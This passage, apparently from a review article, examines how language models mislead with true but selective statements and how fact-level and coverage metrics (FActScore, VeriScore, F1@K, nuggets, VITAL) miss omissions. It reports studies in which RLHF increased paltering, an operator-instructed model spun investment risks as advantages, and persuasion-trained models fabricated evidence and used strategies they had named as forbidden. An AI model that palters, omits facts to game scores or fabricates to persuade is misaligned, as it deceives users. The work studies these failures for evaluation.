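| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |

It is unclear from the paper's text whether the rises are relative or in percentage points. If 20% of answers contained paltering before RLHF, a relative rise of 57.8% would bring the share to about 32%, while a rise of 57.8 points would bring it to about 78%. The reported 48% increase in satisfaction, which left more than 80% of answers with the top rating after RLHF, is ambiguous in the same way.

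The utility columns come from a regression on how well customers' actual choices turned out. Each coefficient estimates how much utility changes when an answer has that label and the other three labels stay the same. On this estimate, paltering became nearly twice as harmful after RLHF and overtook unverified claims as the most harmful of the four. But the regression compares different answers, not the same answer with and without paltering. When the cheapest product lacks the feature, the assistant has more to hide, and customers may do worse whether or not it palters, so some of the −0.89 could reflect the scenario rather than the paltering.

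Liang and colleagues also asked the model directly whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. It is near 0 when claims consistently follow or reverse beliefs, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. This result favours incentive over ignorance as the explanation for the false claims. It is weaker evidence about paltering, because a model can palter while every explicit claim it makes agrees with its beliefs.

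These figures may not apply to current commercial models. The RLHF comparison covers two small models, the newer from 2024, trained towards one crude goal. On two other sets of prompts, the reported rise in paltering was much smaller, at 7.9% and 4.1%.

The paltering label is also unreliable. When ten people judged each of 30 conversations, their agreement on paltering was 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the four labels, alpha ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. The judge model matched the majority view on paltering in 70% of cases. The raters probably disagreed partly because they saw only the user's question and the assistant's reply. Someone who read only the vacuum cleaner conversation could not know that the table left Option B's filter blank. The low agreement weakens the study's measurements, but it also supports the idea that raters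 have trouble penalising omissions.

### Rewards for factual precision

A developer could instead reward factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that pass a check against sources. This would penalise the false claims about vacuum cleaners, but it could encourage omissions in another way. If k of an answer's n claims pass, adding a claim that passes with probability q changes the expected score from k/n to (k + q)/(n + 1), which is higher only if q is greater than k/n. When the rest of an answer scores 95%, leaving out a claim with less than a 95% chance of passing therefore raises the expected score, no matter how much the reader needs that claim.

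The six claims in the screening answer are sure to pass, so it scores 100%. Suppose the death counts would pass with probability 0.9 and the number of harmless cases, on which sources differ, with probability 0.7. Adding both lowers the expected score to 7.6/8, or 95%, even though these are the two facts that would correct the reader's mistake. The reward also encourages vagueness, because "Some people need follow-up tests" is more likely to pass than a figure that a source might contradict.

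Rewarding coverage as well could reverse this if the list of relevant facts includes those two. If the list contains mostly minor facts, the model would learn to add those. The calculation shows only which way the reward pushes a model. The size of the effect in a real model depends on its training and on what else the reward includes.

### Brevity and the loss of caveats

A short answer has to leave things out, and it misleads if it drops the caveats first. An assistant that stores user preferences may shorten its answers for someone listed as preferring brief ones. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how such preferences affect whether answers include facts critical to a decision. Five models omitted these facts without telling the user at rates from 0.07 to 0.49. Much of the missing content returned when the researchers set the points the answer had to make before applying the user's profile.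 This suggests that the models often had the information but left it out when tailoring the answer to the user.

Caveats can also disappear when several models discuss a question, as some systems have them do to try to improve their answers. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked this loss fact by fact in 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split each case into atomic facts, 12 to 16 on average, and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judged the issue. Four copies of the same model, each given some of the facts and an assigned opinion, then discussed the question for three rounds.

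Together, the first posts contained nearly all the facts. After three rounds on the news stories, with every agent reading every other agent's posts, GPT-4.1's agents collectively retained 32% of the critical facts, Gemini 3 Flash's 65% and Qwen 3.5 Flash's 72%. The paper also reports much larger losses for individual agents, but these are harder to interpret because each agent's score is the number of facts it kept divided by the number that appear in either its starting set or its latest post. An agent that kept all five of its facts and learned five more from the others would score only 50%. The collective figure does not have this problem because the agents together start with all the facts.

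Wan and colleagues tested whether the loss mattered by giving GPT-5 the full list of facts and the surviving ones, meaning those that at least one agent still mentioned. They then asked it whether the surviving facts would significantly mislead a reader. The table gives the share of cases in which GPT-5 answered yes.

| | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 31.0% | 52.8% | 64.5% |
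| News stories | 33.9% | 49.3% | 58.4% |

These rates count misleading sets of true facts, which few other measures do, but they depend on GPT-5's judgement. In the paper, human annotators checked whether critical facts were important and whether agents' posts matched their instructions, but they did not check the "misleading" labels. GPT-5 also judged a list of facts rather than the agent's actual post, which might have warned the reader that something was missing.

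The paper reports even higher rates, around 90% or more, for the facts that all four agents still mentioned. That result is weak evidence about the effect of discussion, because the agents started with few facts in common and the rate hardly changed between rounds.

The number of facts kept explains only part of the distortion. Its correlation with the misleading label was −0.26 for the dilemmas and −0.31 for the news stories, so it also mattered which facts were lost. The facts that were kept were somewhat more abstract than those that were lost, averaging 2.73 versus 2.33 on a five-point scale. For example, a discussion of screening might keep "screening has benefits and risks" but lose the 30 harmless cases.

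The need to be brief probably contributed to the loss of facts. Agents were instructed to keep their facts and details but write only a single paragraph, and fitting everything in became harder as they took in one another's arguments. Wan and colleagues separately asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly. GPT-4.1, which lost the most facts in discussion, averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini. But repeated rewriting cannot explain the whole loss. When GPT-4.1's agents revised their news posts three times without reading anyone else's, the share of critical facts they kept fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 in discussion.

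Telling agents to be stubborn preserved more of their disagreements but barely affected how many facts they retained. Mixing model families helped more. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents retained 60% of the critical facts in the news stories, while a group of three different GPT models retained 36%.

### The user's framing and the operator's interests

A model can also emphasise different things depending on who is asking. When Liang and colleagues added a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions, the judge labelled 19% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers as paltering, up from 0% without the viewpoint. A user who reveals her opinion may get true statements chosen to agree with it.

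The operator (the business that deploys the model) can also have an interest in what the user believes. In another of Liang and colleagues' scenarios, the operator instructed GPT-4o-mini to pitch an investment fund with high risks and opaque strategies. The user said she assumed the risks weren't really a concern. The model acknowledged that the strategies might not be fully transparent, but presented this as an advantage, saying it let the fund act flexibly and seize opportunities.

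In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 economic model of advice from an interested party, an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message that the listener cannot check. The listener then chooses an action, and the message affects payoffs only through that choice. In one example, the listener wants the action to equal the number, and the adviser wants it to be 0.1 higher. The listener cannot trust an exact report, because the adviser would inflate it. In the standard version, where all numbers are equally likely and losses grow with the square of the error, the most informative message that both can rely on is a truthful but vague report of whether the number is above or below 0.3. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) turns this game into a benchmark with a language model as the adviser, and compares instructions that stress its payoff with instructions that stress honesty.

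Knowing what the adviser wants protects the listener in this game. She hears "above 0.3", assumes about 0.65, and is right on average. But a customer who doesn't know that a shop's assistant has a sales target has no reason to discount its advice. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) compares three versions of the operator's instructions. One gives the assistant no goal, one gives it an overt goal, and one tells it to hide the goal and "write the way a neutral, balanced advisor would". Since the customer's message can stay the same, differences between the replies can be traced to the instructions.

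A model trained to persuade can go beyond selecting true facts and start fabricating claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed set of evidence. Another model played the juror, and the reward depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief moved towards conviction. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the average shift had risen from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model. The prosecutors' fabricated claims had also increased, from about one per trial to more than six.

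We cannot tell from this experiment whether selective use of true evidence increased, because the instructions allowed the prosecutor to choose what to reveal and the researchers classed framing as a legitimate strategy. One of their example trials suggests how selective evidence and fabrication can combine. Two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. In the first round, the trained model relied mostly on real evidence, though it overstated who could enter the room where police found the clothes. It left out testimony from one defendant's wife that she had carried the bag into another room. The juror's estimate of guilt rose from 10% to 45%. In the second round, the model invented a handwritten confession and a surveillance video.

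Fabrication was an easy way to earn the reward because the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Wei and colleagues then added a penalty for each of 11 misaligned strategies, which reduced their use by more than half. Coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe, fell further than fabrication and other distortions. Selective emphasis carried no penalty, so a model deterred from inventing a confession would still gain by leaving out the wife's testimony. Whether the models used selective emphasis more after the change is an open question, and it is important for developers who penalise only false statements.

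Written rules alone had little lasting effect. Before training, instructions that defined and prohibited the 11 strategies reduced their use by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one, but the models quickly returned to them once training rewarded only persuasion. In some cases, the model used strategies that its written reasoning had identified as forbidden. A developer's rule against misleading emphasis is likely to have little lasting effect too if training rewards such emphasis. The evidence comes from simulated jurors and models with at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models might follow such rules better.

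### Telling incentive, ignorance and brevity apart

Shi and colleagues distinguish behavioural deception, which doesn't require a goal, from strategic deception, which does. A model might omit a fact from a summary by accident or to protect a goal, and the two summaries can be identical. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to change the conditions and check whether the model still omits the fact.

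| Cause | Ask for the missing fact directly | Allow a longer answer | Reverse what the operator or user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The model cannot supply it | It stays missing | It stays missing |
| Brevity | The model supplies it | It appears | Little changes |
| Incentive | The model supplies it | More favourable facts fill the space | The omissions switch sides |

In the vacuum cleaner case, for example, an evaluator could tell the assistant that the shop would rather sell Option C. If the assistant then pointed out that Option B's filter type was unknown, neither ignorance nor lack of space could explain why it hadn't said so before. Changing the shop's preference is more informative than checking whether a single answer is one-sided. A model that chose six facts at random from six favourable and six unfavourable ones would pick all the favourable ones only once in 924 attempts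 on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation for such an answer, but the favourable facts might be more important.

An evaluator can't detect an incentive that training builds into every answer, such as a general tendency to please the user, by reversing the operator's interest. The evaluator would need to compare versions of the model from before and after the relevant training, as Liang and colleagues did, and check that both versions can supply the missing fact.

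Direct questions can also give misleading results, because what a model recognises depends on the context. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether claims they had fabricated were true. The models accepted more of the fabrications when asked during the trial than outside it. They also became worse at recognising the same fabrications as training went on, so an incentive can produce something that looks like ignorance. After the researchers trained them to detect fabrications almost perfectly, the models still used about as many misaligned strategies as before, so in this case better detection did not remove the incentive.

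Incentives can also make answers short. If raters prefer short answers, training will reward the model for leaving facts out, and raters are least likely to penalize it for omitting facts they don't notice are missing. Allowing a longer answer might restore those facts, which would show that brevity was the immediate cause, but to prevent the omissions, a developer would still have to change what the raters reward.

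## How answers are scored fact by fact, and what the score ignores

Developers who want to reward factual precision in long answers usually measure it with decompose-and-verify, in which a language model splits an answer into atomic claims and checks each one against a source. This can catch false statements, but averaging the results discards the information an evaluator would need to notice that the screening answer is misleading.

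### From an answer to a score

Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Screening finds the disease earlier, and it cuts deaths by 20%." A typical system would process it in five steps.

1. Split the sentence into "Screening finds the disease earlier" and "It cuts deaths by 20%."
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "screening" and naming the disease.
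3. Retrieve passages about each claim from the web or from a fixed source such as Wikipedia.
4. Ask a model whether the passages support the claim.
5. Average the verdicts over the whole answer.

The best-known version of the last step comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. For an answer y that splits into n atomic claims, the score is

f(y) = (number of claims that the source supports) / n

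A model's FActScore is the average of f over the questions it answers, so refusals don't count. Min and colleagues scored claims instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They tested the method on biographies of 183 people, checking the claims against Wikipedia. Human checkers scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%. Those models are long out of date, but later systems still build on the formula.

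The screening answer has six claims, all true, so it scores 6/6, or 1.0. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) notes that the original FActScore software also penalises answers with fewer than 10 claims, so it would give the screening answer less than 1.0. But the penalty depends only on the number of claims, so an answer with ten true but unhelpful claims would avoid it.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia satisfy them fairly well, but medical advice often doesn't. In the screening answer, for example, "The test is quick" matters less than the 20% cut in deaths.

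### What an average over separate claims cannot register

The score is the number of claims in the answer that the source supports, divided by the total number of claims in the answer. Nothing else about the answer affects the score.

The score is a sum over the claims, so rearranging them doesn't change it. The company history from earlier scores the same whether the board replaces the chief executive before or after profits fall. MontageLie, discussed in a later section, is built on this weakness. In a real system, reordering can affect the score only if it changes which claims the splitter extracts, as it might if a sentence began with "as a result".

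Deleting a true claim from an all-true answer changes the score from n/n to (n − 1)/(n − 1), which is still 1. The screening answer has six claims, and all 63 versions that keep at least one of them score 1.0, including the version that consists only of "The test is quick." Adding the death counts and the harmless cases gives 8/8, so the corrected answer gets the same score as the misleading one.

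In an answer with n claims, each true claim adds 1/n to the score, however important it is. Suppose the hiking answer makes 40 true claims about bears and one false claim about rivers, which are the main danger. It still scores 40/41, or about 98%.

A link between two facts affects the score only if the answer states the link and the splitter extracts it as a claim. The simvastatin answer, which says that an enzyme breaks the drug down and that grapefruit juice blocks the enzyme, scores 2/2. An answer that also concludes that the juice lets the drug build up in the blood scores 3/3. The ChatGPT biographies in Min and colleagues' study averaged about 35 claims, which form 595 pairs. Most pairs have no connection worth mentioning, but checking claims one at a time doesn't show which pairs do.

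Stating how facts are connected can even lower the score. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a claim that winning a 1968 championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A source might confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one solidified the other. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for the rest, often because they didn't mention part of the claim or didn't confirm how its parts were connected. Their scoring method, VeriScore, counts inconclusive claims as unsupported. Training a model to raise such a score could therefore reward listing facts without explaining how they fit together.

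Min and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can omit something significant even if the source supports every statement in it. Their example is a biography of Mary I of England that says she was queen from 1553 and that she lost her place in the line of succession when her father annulled his marriage to her mother, but never explains how she regained it. They also note that FActScore may not suit human writing that contains intentional or implicit deception.

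### Adding a reward for length

A model can raise its factual precision by making fewer claims. Jerry Wei and colleagues tried to correct for this in SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a 2024 system that checks claims with Google Search. They combined precision with a measure they called recall, and VeriScore adopted the same formula. If an answer has n claims, of which the evidence supports S, then

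P = S/n  R = min(S/K, 1)  F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

Here K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall, and an answer with no supported claims scores 0. Recall usually means the share of relevant items that a system finds, but this formula doesn't use a list of relevant facts, so any supported claim counts towards K.

With K = 8, the screening answer has P = 1 and R = 6/8 = 0.75, so F1@8 is 1.5/1.75, or 0.86. The table compares this answer with some variations. The trivial truths could be "Clinics offer the test" and "Patients receive their results afterwards."

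| Version of the screening answer | Claims | Factual precision | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "The test is quick" | 1 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| The original six claims, in any order | 6 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| The original plus two trivial truths | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The original plus the death counts and harmless cases | 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

F1@K penalises the one-sentence answer, but it gives full marks to both the padded answer and the corrected one, even though the padded answer still omits the two facts the reader needs.

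The splitter can also increase the number of claims without any change to the text. Song and colleagues' raters found that SAFE had split praise for a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." If a splitter divided each of the first two screening claims in two, the original answer would have eight supported claims and an F1@8 of 1.0.

The choice of K also affects the score. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that models produced for each kind of question, which ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for prompts designed to draw out long factual answers. The standard for a complete answer therefore depends on how much other models write. One version of GPT-3.5 scored an average of 56.0 and a later version 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences,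 down from 16. They say it is debatable whether longer answers should always score higher.

### How splitting strips conditions

Splitting an answer into separate claims for checking can remove its conditions. Huang and colleagues studied this problem in answers to patients' questions. One answer said that if the tests were rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore's splitting prompt turned this into claims that included "The tests are rare" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The first claim presents a condition as a fact, and the second omits the condition. A checker that marked the first claim false would penalise the answer for a claim it didn't contain.

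This matters because a misleading answer may differ from a good one only in leaving out a condition. Suppose an answer says the home battery will power the house for a day if an electrician has fitted a backup switch. If the splitter drops everything after "if", the checker gets the same claim as it would from an answer that never mentioned the switch.

Huang and colleagues wrote a prompt, MedScore, that tells the splitter to keep conditions and gives it eight medical examples. Two annotators then labelled the claims that different splitting methods extracted from the same three chatbot answers. The table gives their rounded averages and the scores that 300 answers received when only the splitting method changed. The researchers left out answers from which a method extracted no claims.

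| Splitting method | Claims from three answers | Valid claims | Claims missing a condition or modifier | Score using GPT-4o's own knowledge | Score using medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 | 17 | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 | 4 | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 | 0 | 82% | 65% |

Three answers are too few to establish how often each method drops conditions. The scores are better evidence that the splitting method matters, because changing it moved the score for largely the same answers by 50 points when GPT-4o did the checking. VeriScore scored high partly because it checked fewer claims. It extracted an average of 3.9 per answer, compared with MedScore's 13.6, and none from 44 of the 300 answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that even a good splitter cannot measure what an answer omits, and call this a challenge for future work on medical safety.

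### Repairs to splitting and checking

FActScore skips the second of the five steps, rewriting claims to stand alone, so its checker may receive "He was a director" with no indication of who "he" is. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) tested rewriting on biographies by 12 language models. The average score was 33% with splitting alone and 46% when a model then rewrote the claims.

However, rewriting can introduce errors. One biography correctly said that the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera began his wrestling career. The rewritten claim added that he was also known by a name that belongs to a different wrestler, so the checker rejected the whole claim.

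Wanner and colleagues' own method, DnDScore, keeps the short claim and supplies the rewritten version only as context. The checker is told to judge the short claim, which it correctly accepted in the wrestler's case. Context can also expose an error. The checker accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" by itself, but rejected it when the context named a sitcom in which Perry wasn't the lead.

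Supplying the original sentence as context raised the average score from 33% to 42%. In a version that split and rewrote claims in one step, adding context changed 17% of verdicts, nearly all from unsupported to supported. Without context, the checker may have rejected true claims because it was unclear whom they were about. But the extra text may also have simply made the checker more lenient, and the experiment didn't compare the new verdicts with human labels.

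VeriScore tries to avoid bad claims by extracting only verifiable ones, meaning those that describe a single event or state along with any details needed to identify it, such as a time or place. The splitter reads up to three sentences before each sentence and one after, so it can fill in names. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. But they were choosing the list with more verifiable and less unverifiable content, so their preferences are little evidence of whether the lists contained the most important claims. VeriScore also ignores advice. If the screening answer ended with "You should have the test", that sentence could influence the reader more than any other but would not affect the score.

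*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, August 2026) attaches conditions to claims in a more structured way. In the paper's example, the sentence is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." TriQua extracts the base fact that France has 64.5 million people and attaches the year and the exclusion as two qualifiers. The checker judges the fact with its qualifiers and marks any part that is wrong. The base fact and the qualifiers each count as one unit, and repeated units count only once. If only the year were wrong, the sentence would score 2/3, whereas a method that judged it as one claim would give it 0.

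Partial credit makes the score more precise, but it counts the parts equally, even when some matter more. Suppose a drug is safe at two tablets a week and an answer says two tablets a day. If TriQua treated "a day" as a qualifier, the answer could receive half marks even though it recommends seven times the safe dose.

All these repairs work on the sentences in an answer. They can keep the detail about the backup switch with the claim about the battery, but only if the answer mentions the switch.

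### How well the scores match human judgements

The evidence on how well answers are split into claims varies with the kind of text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers, drawn from biographies and similar factual text. They found one claim that misrepresented the answer, 13 that made no sense without context, and three missing claims. This is far better than the result for medical answers, where Huang and colleagues judged only 14 of the 75 claims produced by FActScore's prompt to be valid. However, their criteria were stricter and also excluded claims that no reference work could confirm. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) warns that the quality of splitting "is not guaranteed". People can judge that quality fairly consistently, since all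 three of the study's annotators agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the criterion.

Automatic scores for whole answers can match human scores well. Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore data. The correlation ranged from 0.89 to 0.91 across five models that did the splitting and checking, and the average difference was about 8 percentage points. VeriScore did almost as well, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.89 and an average difference of about 9 points. But biographies are among the easiest texts to check this way, and these date from 2023.

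Agreement about individual sentences is weaker. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) tested several methods on 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 long answers, plus two scientific datasets. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported sentences that a method accepts and the share of unsupported sentences that it rejects. Guessing would give 50%. SAFE averaged 53.5%, VeriScore 58% to 64.5% depending on the underlying model, and the paper's own method, ElementCheck, 65% to 70%.

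ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues' own method, checks simple sentences whole and complex ones part by part. Methods that score claims may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to match those claims back to sentences. VeriScore scored 74.4% and ElementCheck 73.8% on 2,468 sentences for which both gave a verdict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sentence-level checking only partly addresses broader causal reasoning and evidence spread over several paragraphs.

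A fact-checking method can be accurate overall and still miss most errors. With one round of searching and GPT-4o-mini as the checker, ElementCheck judged 79% of sentences correctly but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. Searching again for the doubtful parts raised the share of unsupported sentences it caught to 52%.

A method can match human scores for whole answers while misjudging many claims, if its mistakes cancel out. Suppose 30 of an answer's 40 claims are true, and a checker wrongly rejects five true claims and wrongly accepts five false ones. It still reports the correct score of 75%, even though it missed half of the false claims. Min and colleagues found that their automatic scores came within two percentage points of human scores when they chose the best checker for each model, but the checker that judged single claims best, ChatGPT, didn't always give the most accurate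 average. These methods are therefore more reliable for comparing models than for identifying which claims to distrust.

Splitting may also be unnecessary for short texts. When Liu and colleagues gave models short claims along with the relevant evidence, judging each claim whole worked better than splitting it with TriQua. Judging whole claims scored 86.2% with one model and 87.6% with another, while splitting scored 85.9% and 83.5%. These are F1 scores, which here combine how many of the supported claims a method finds with how often it is right when it calls a claim supported.

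### Short-answer tests

Other tests avoid splitting answers into separate facts by using questions that need only one. SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of short factual questions that each have one correct answer. A question in this style might be "How many people per 1,000 die of the disease with screening?", and a grader would only need to check that the answer was 4.

Such tests are easy to grade and useful for finding out what a model knows, including whether it could have left out a fact because it didn't know it. But a one-fact answer can't show how a model orders facts, how much space it gives each one, or how it connects them. A model could correctly answer separate questions about the death counts, the survival rates and the harmless cases and still write the original screening answer.

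Short-answer tests may not predict how accurate a model's long answers will be. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, possibly because early errors lead to later ones.

### The case for checking facts one by one

Despite these limits, fact-level scoring can identify which claims in an answer are false. If the screening answer had claimed that screening cuts deaths by 80%, a working check would lower its precision to 5/6 and flag that sentence. A test of readers' beliefs might show that people overestimated the benefit, but not which sentence was responsible. Fact-level scoring also leaves a record of each claim, the evidence and the verdict, so a person who doubts the result can inspect it. Reviewing the rejected claims and a sample of the accepted ones partly makes up for unreliable verdicts.

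Models also still make false and unsupported statements, which Liu and colleagues describe as a major barrier to reliable use in 2026, although they don't give a rate. In *Faithful by Design*, the small test of clinical trial summaries described earlier, unsupported claims were the models' worst fault. An evaluator who stopped checking facts to study framing could praise a clear, well-proportioned answer whose death counts were invented.

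Min and colleagues present FActScore as a measure of precision only, and recommend reporting it with the refusal rate and the average number of claims per answer. This makes it harder for a model to score well by saying very little. The two extra figures would not distinguish the padded screening answer from the corrected one, because both contain eight claims and score 1.0.

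## How coverage of the important facts is measured, and where it falls short

To find what an answer omits, an evaluator needs a list of facts that a good answer would contain, drawn from something other than the answer being evaluated. Coverage is the share of those facts that the answer contains. It distinguishes the padded screening answer from the corrected one if the list includes the death counts and the harmless cases but leaves out the trivial truths.

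### Nuggets, from human assessors to AutoNuggetizer

Researchers who evaluate search systems call the facts on such a list nuggets. The method comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot with 25 questions, including "Who is Christopher Reeve?" For each question, an assessor read every system's answer and the question author's own definition, and listed the relevant facts. The assessor marked some of them as vital, meaning that a good definition had to include them, and then checked which of the listed facts each answer contained. The vital facts about Reeve were his acting, his accident and his treatment. One answer gave the acting and the accident but not the treatment, so it covered 2/3 of the vital facts.

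Coverage alone would reward a system for returning every document it had, so Voorhees also penalised length. If an answer contains v of the V vital facts and o other facts from the list, then

R = v/V  P = min(1, 100(v + o)/length)  F = 26PR/(25P + R)

Length is the number of characters, excluding spaces. In F, coverage of the vital facts (R) is five times as important as concision (P).

Suppose the list of facts for the screening question consists of the answer's six claims, the death counts and the harmless cases. The answer then covers 6 of 8 facts, or 75%. If the vital facts are the death counts, the harmless cases and the need for follow-up tests, it covers only 1 of 3. The answer is short enough that P = 1, so F is about 0.34, even though its factual precision was perfect.

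Voorhees's assessors also rated each answer's organisation from 0 to 10, giving high marks to answers that put the more important information first. Their overall scores differed largely because they interpreted this scale differently. The nugget score does not depend on the order in which information appears.

Drawing up lists by hand is slow. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, report that NIST assessors needed about two and a half hours per question. Their AutoNuggetizer hands the work to a language model, GPT-4o in their tests:

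1. Pool the passages that search systems found for the question, and discard the irrelevant ones.
2. Have the model read the rest and build a list of up to 30 short facts.
3. Have it label each fact "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if the fact is worthwhile but not essential, and keep the top 20.
4. For each answer, have it mark every fact as supported, partially supported or not supported.

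The main score, Vital Strict, is the share of vital facts that the answer fully supports. All Strict is the share of all listed facts, vital or not, that it fully supports. One test question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Pradeep and colleagues show five facts from its list, four of them vital. The sample answer fully supported two vital facts, that the rulers captured and sold slaves and that their involvement was crucial. It only partly supported a third, that they exchanged slaves for firearms, and did not mention the wars they waged to capture more slaves. On these five facts, it would score 2/4 on Vital Strict and 2/5 on All Strict.

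The automatic scores rank systems much as people do, but they are far less reliable for single questions. Pradeep and colleagues compared them with scores from a version in which assessors edited the list of facts and did the matching. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For whole systems, τ was 0.887, which means that about 94% of pairs of systems came out in the same order, ignoring ties. Within single questions, τ averaged 0.490, or about 75% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The average rose to 0.662 when the model used the assessors' lists and did only the matching, so a good part of the disagreement is about which facts belong on the list. Pradeep and colleagues call the fully automatic version inadequate for debugging individual answers.

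The next year's test used longer questions with several parts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an additional measure that counts a part as covered if the answer fully supports at least one fact listed under it. This is lenient, because if one part of the screening question were "benefits of screening", an answer could cover it by giving the 20% cut in deaths without the death counts.

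### What happens when the key fact is missing or wrong

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested how scores respond when an answer loses its most important fact. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then made two altered versions of each answer, one with the key fact removed and one with it wrong. In the paper's opening example, the question is how many planets the solar system has. One answer gives the number as eight, one lists the planets without giving the number, and one gives it as nine. All three get similarly high scores for precision and recall, because the number is only one claim among many. The example is a weak illustration of omission because a reader could count the planets in the list, whereas a reader of the screening answer could not work out the death counts.

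Their remedy, a set of measures called VITAL, has a model label the claims in the answer, as well as the facts on the list, by importance to the question:

VITAL precision = (vital claims that the sources support) / (vital claims in the answer)

VITAL recall = (vital facts that the answer contains) / (vital facts on the list)

Two further measures are yes-or-no checks on the whole answer. The first checks whether any vital claim is unsupported, and the second checks whether any vital fact is missing.

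FActScore hardly changed when the key fact was missing. It went from 82.6% to 82.8% on questions with a single correct answer and stayed at 83.6% on open-ended questions. When the key fact was wrong, FActScore fell by about 5 to 7%, while VITAL precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7% on single-answer questions. VITAL precision also barely changed when the fact was missing. VITAL recall dropped with omissions, from 52.4% to 27.5% on single-answer questions, while coverage of the whole list fell only from 27.7% to 19.1%.

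The table gives the percentage of answers that each yes-or-no measure flagged.

| Questions | Reason for the flag | Unaltered | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer | A vital claim is unsupported | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Single-answer | A vital fact is missing | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |
| Open-ended | A vital claim is unsupported | 52.7 | 45.5 | 73.8 |
| Open-ended | A vital fact is missing | 87.2 | 91.2 | 88.6 |

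Checking vital claims catches most of the wrong answers, but it flags fewer answers once the key fact is removed, because a missing claim cannot fail a check. In one of the paper's examples, about who wrote a Whitney Houston song, removing the songwriters' names left no vital claims to check.

The search for missing vital facts is slightly better at detecting omissions. If altered and unaltered answers were equally common, only 56% of flagged answers to single-answer questions would have had their key fact removed. Some of the other flags may also be correct, because GPT-4o could have left out something vital when it first wrote the answers.

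A flag for a missing fact is of little use for open-ended questions, because even good answers often miss one. The lists of vital facts for these questions averaged about ten items, compared with three for single-answer questions. If an answer had a 90% chance of including each fact independently, it would include all three 73% of the time but all ten only 35% of the time. Wanner and colleagues add that it isn't clear which fact matters most in, say, a biography. Whether to take a screening test is a narrower question, but it still depends on several facts.

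### Naming the facts that are missing

A developer can't tell from a score of 1 in 3 what to add to an answer. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of listing the missing facts. Each starts from a set of background texts and also reports the share of the relevant facts in those texts that the answer contains.

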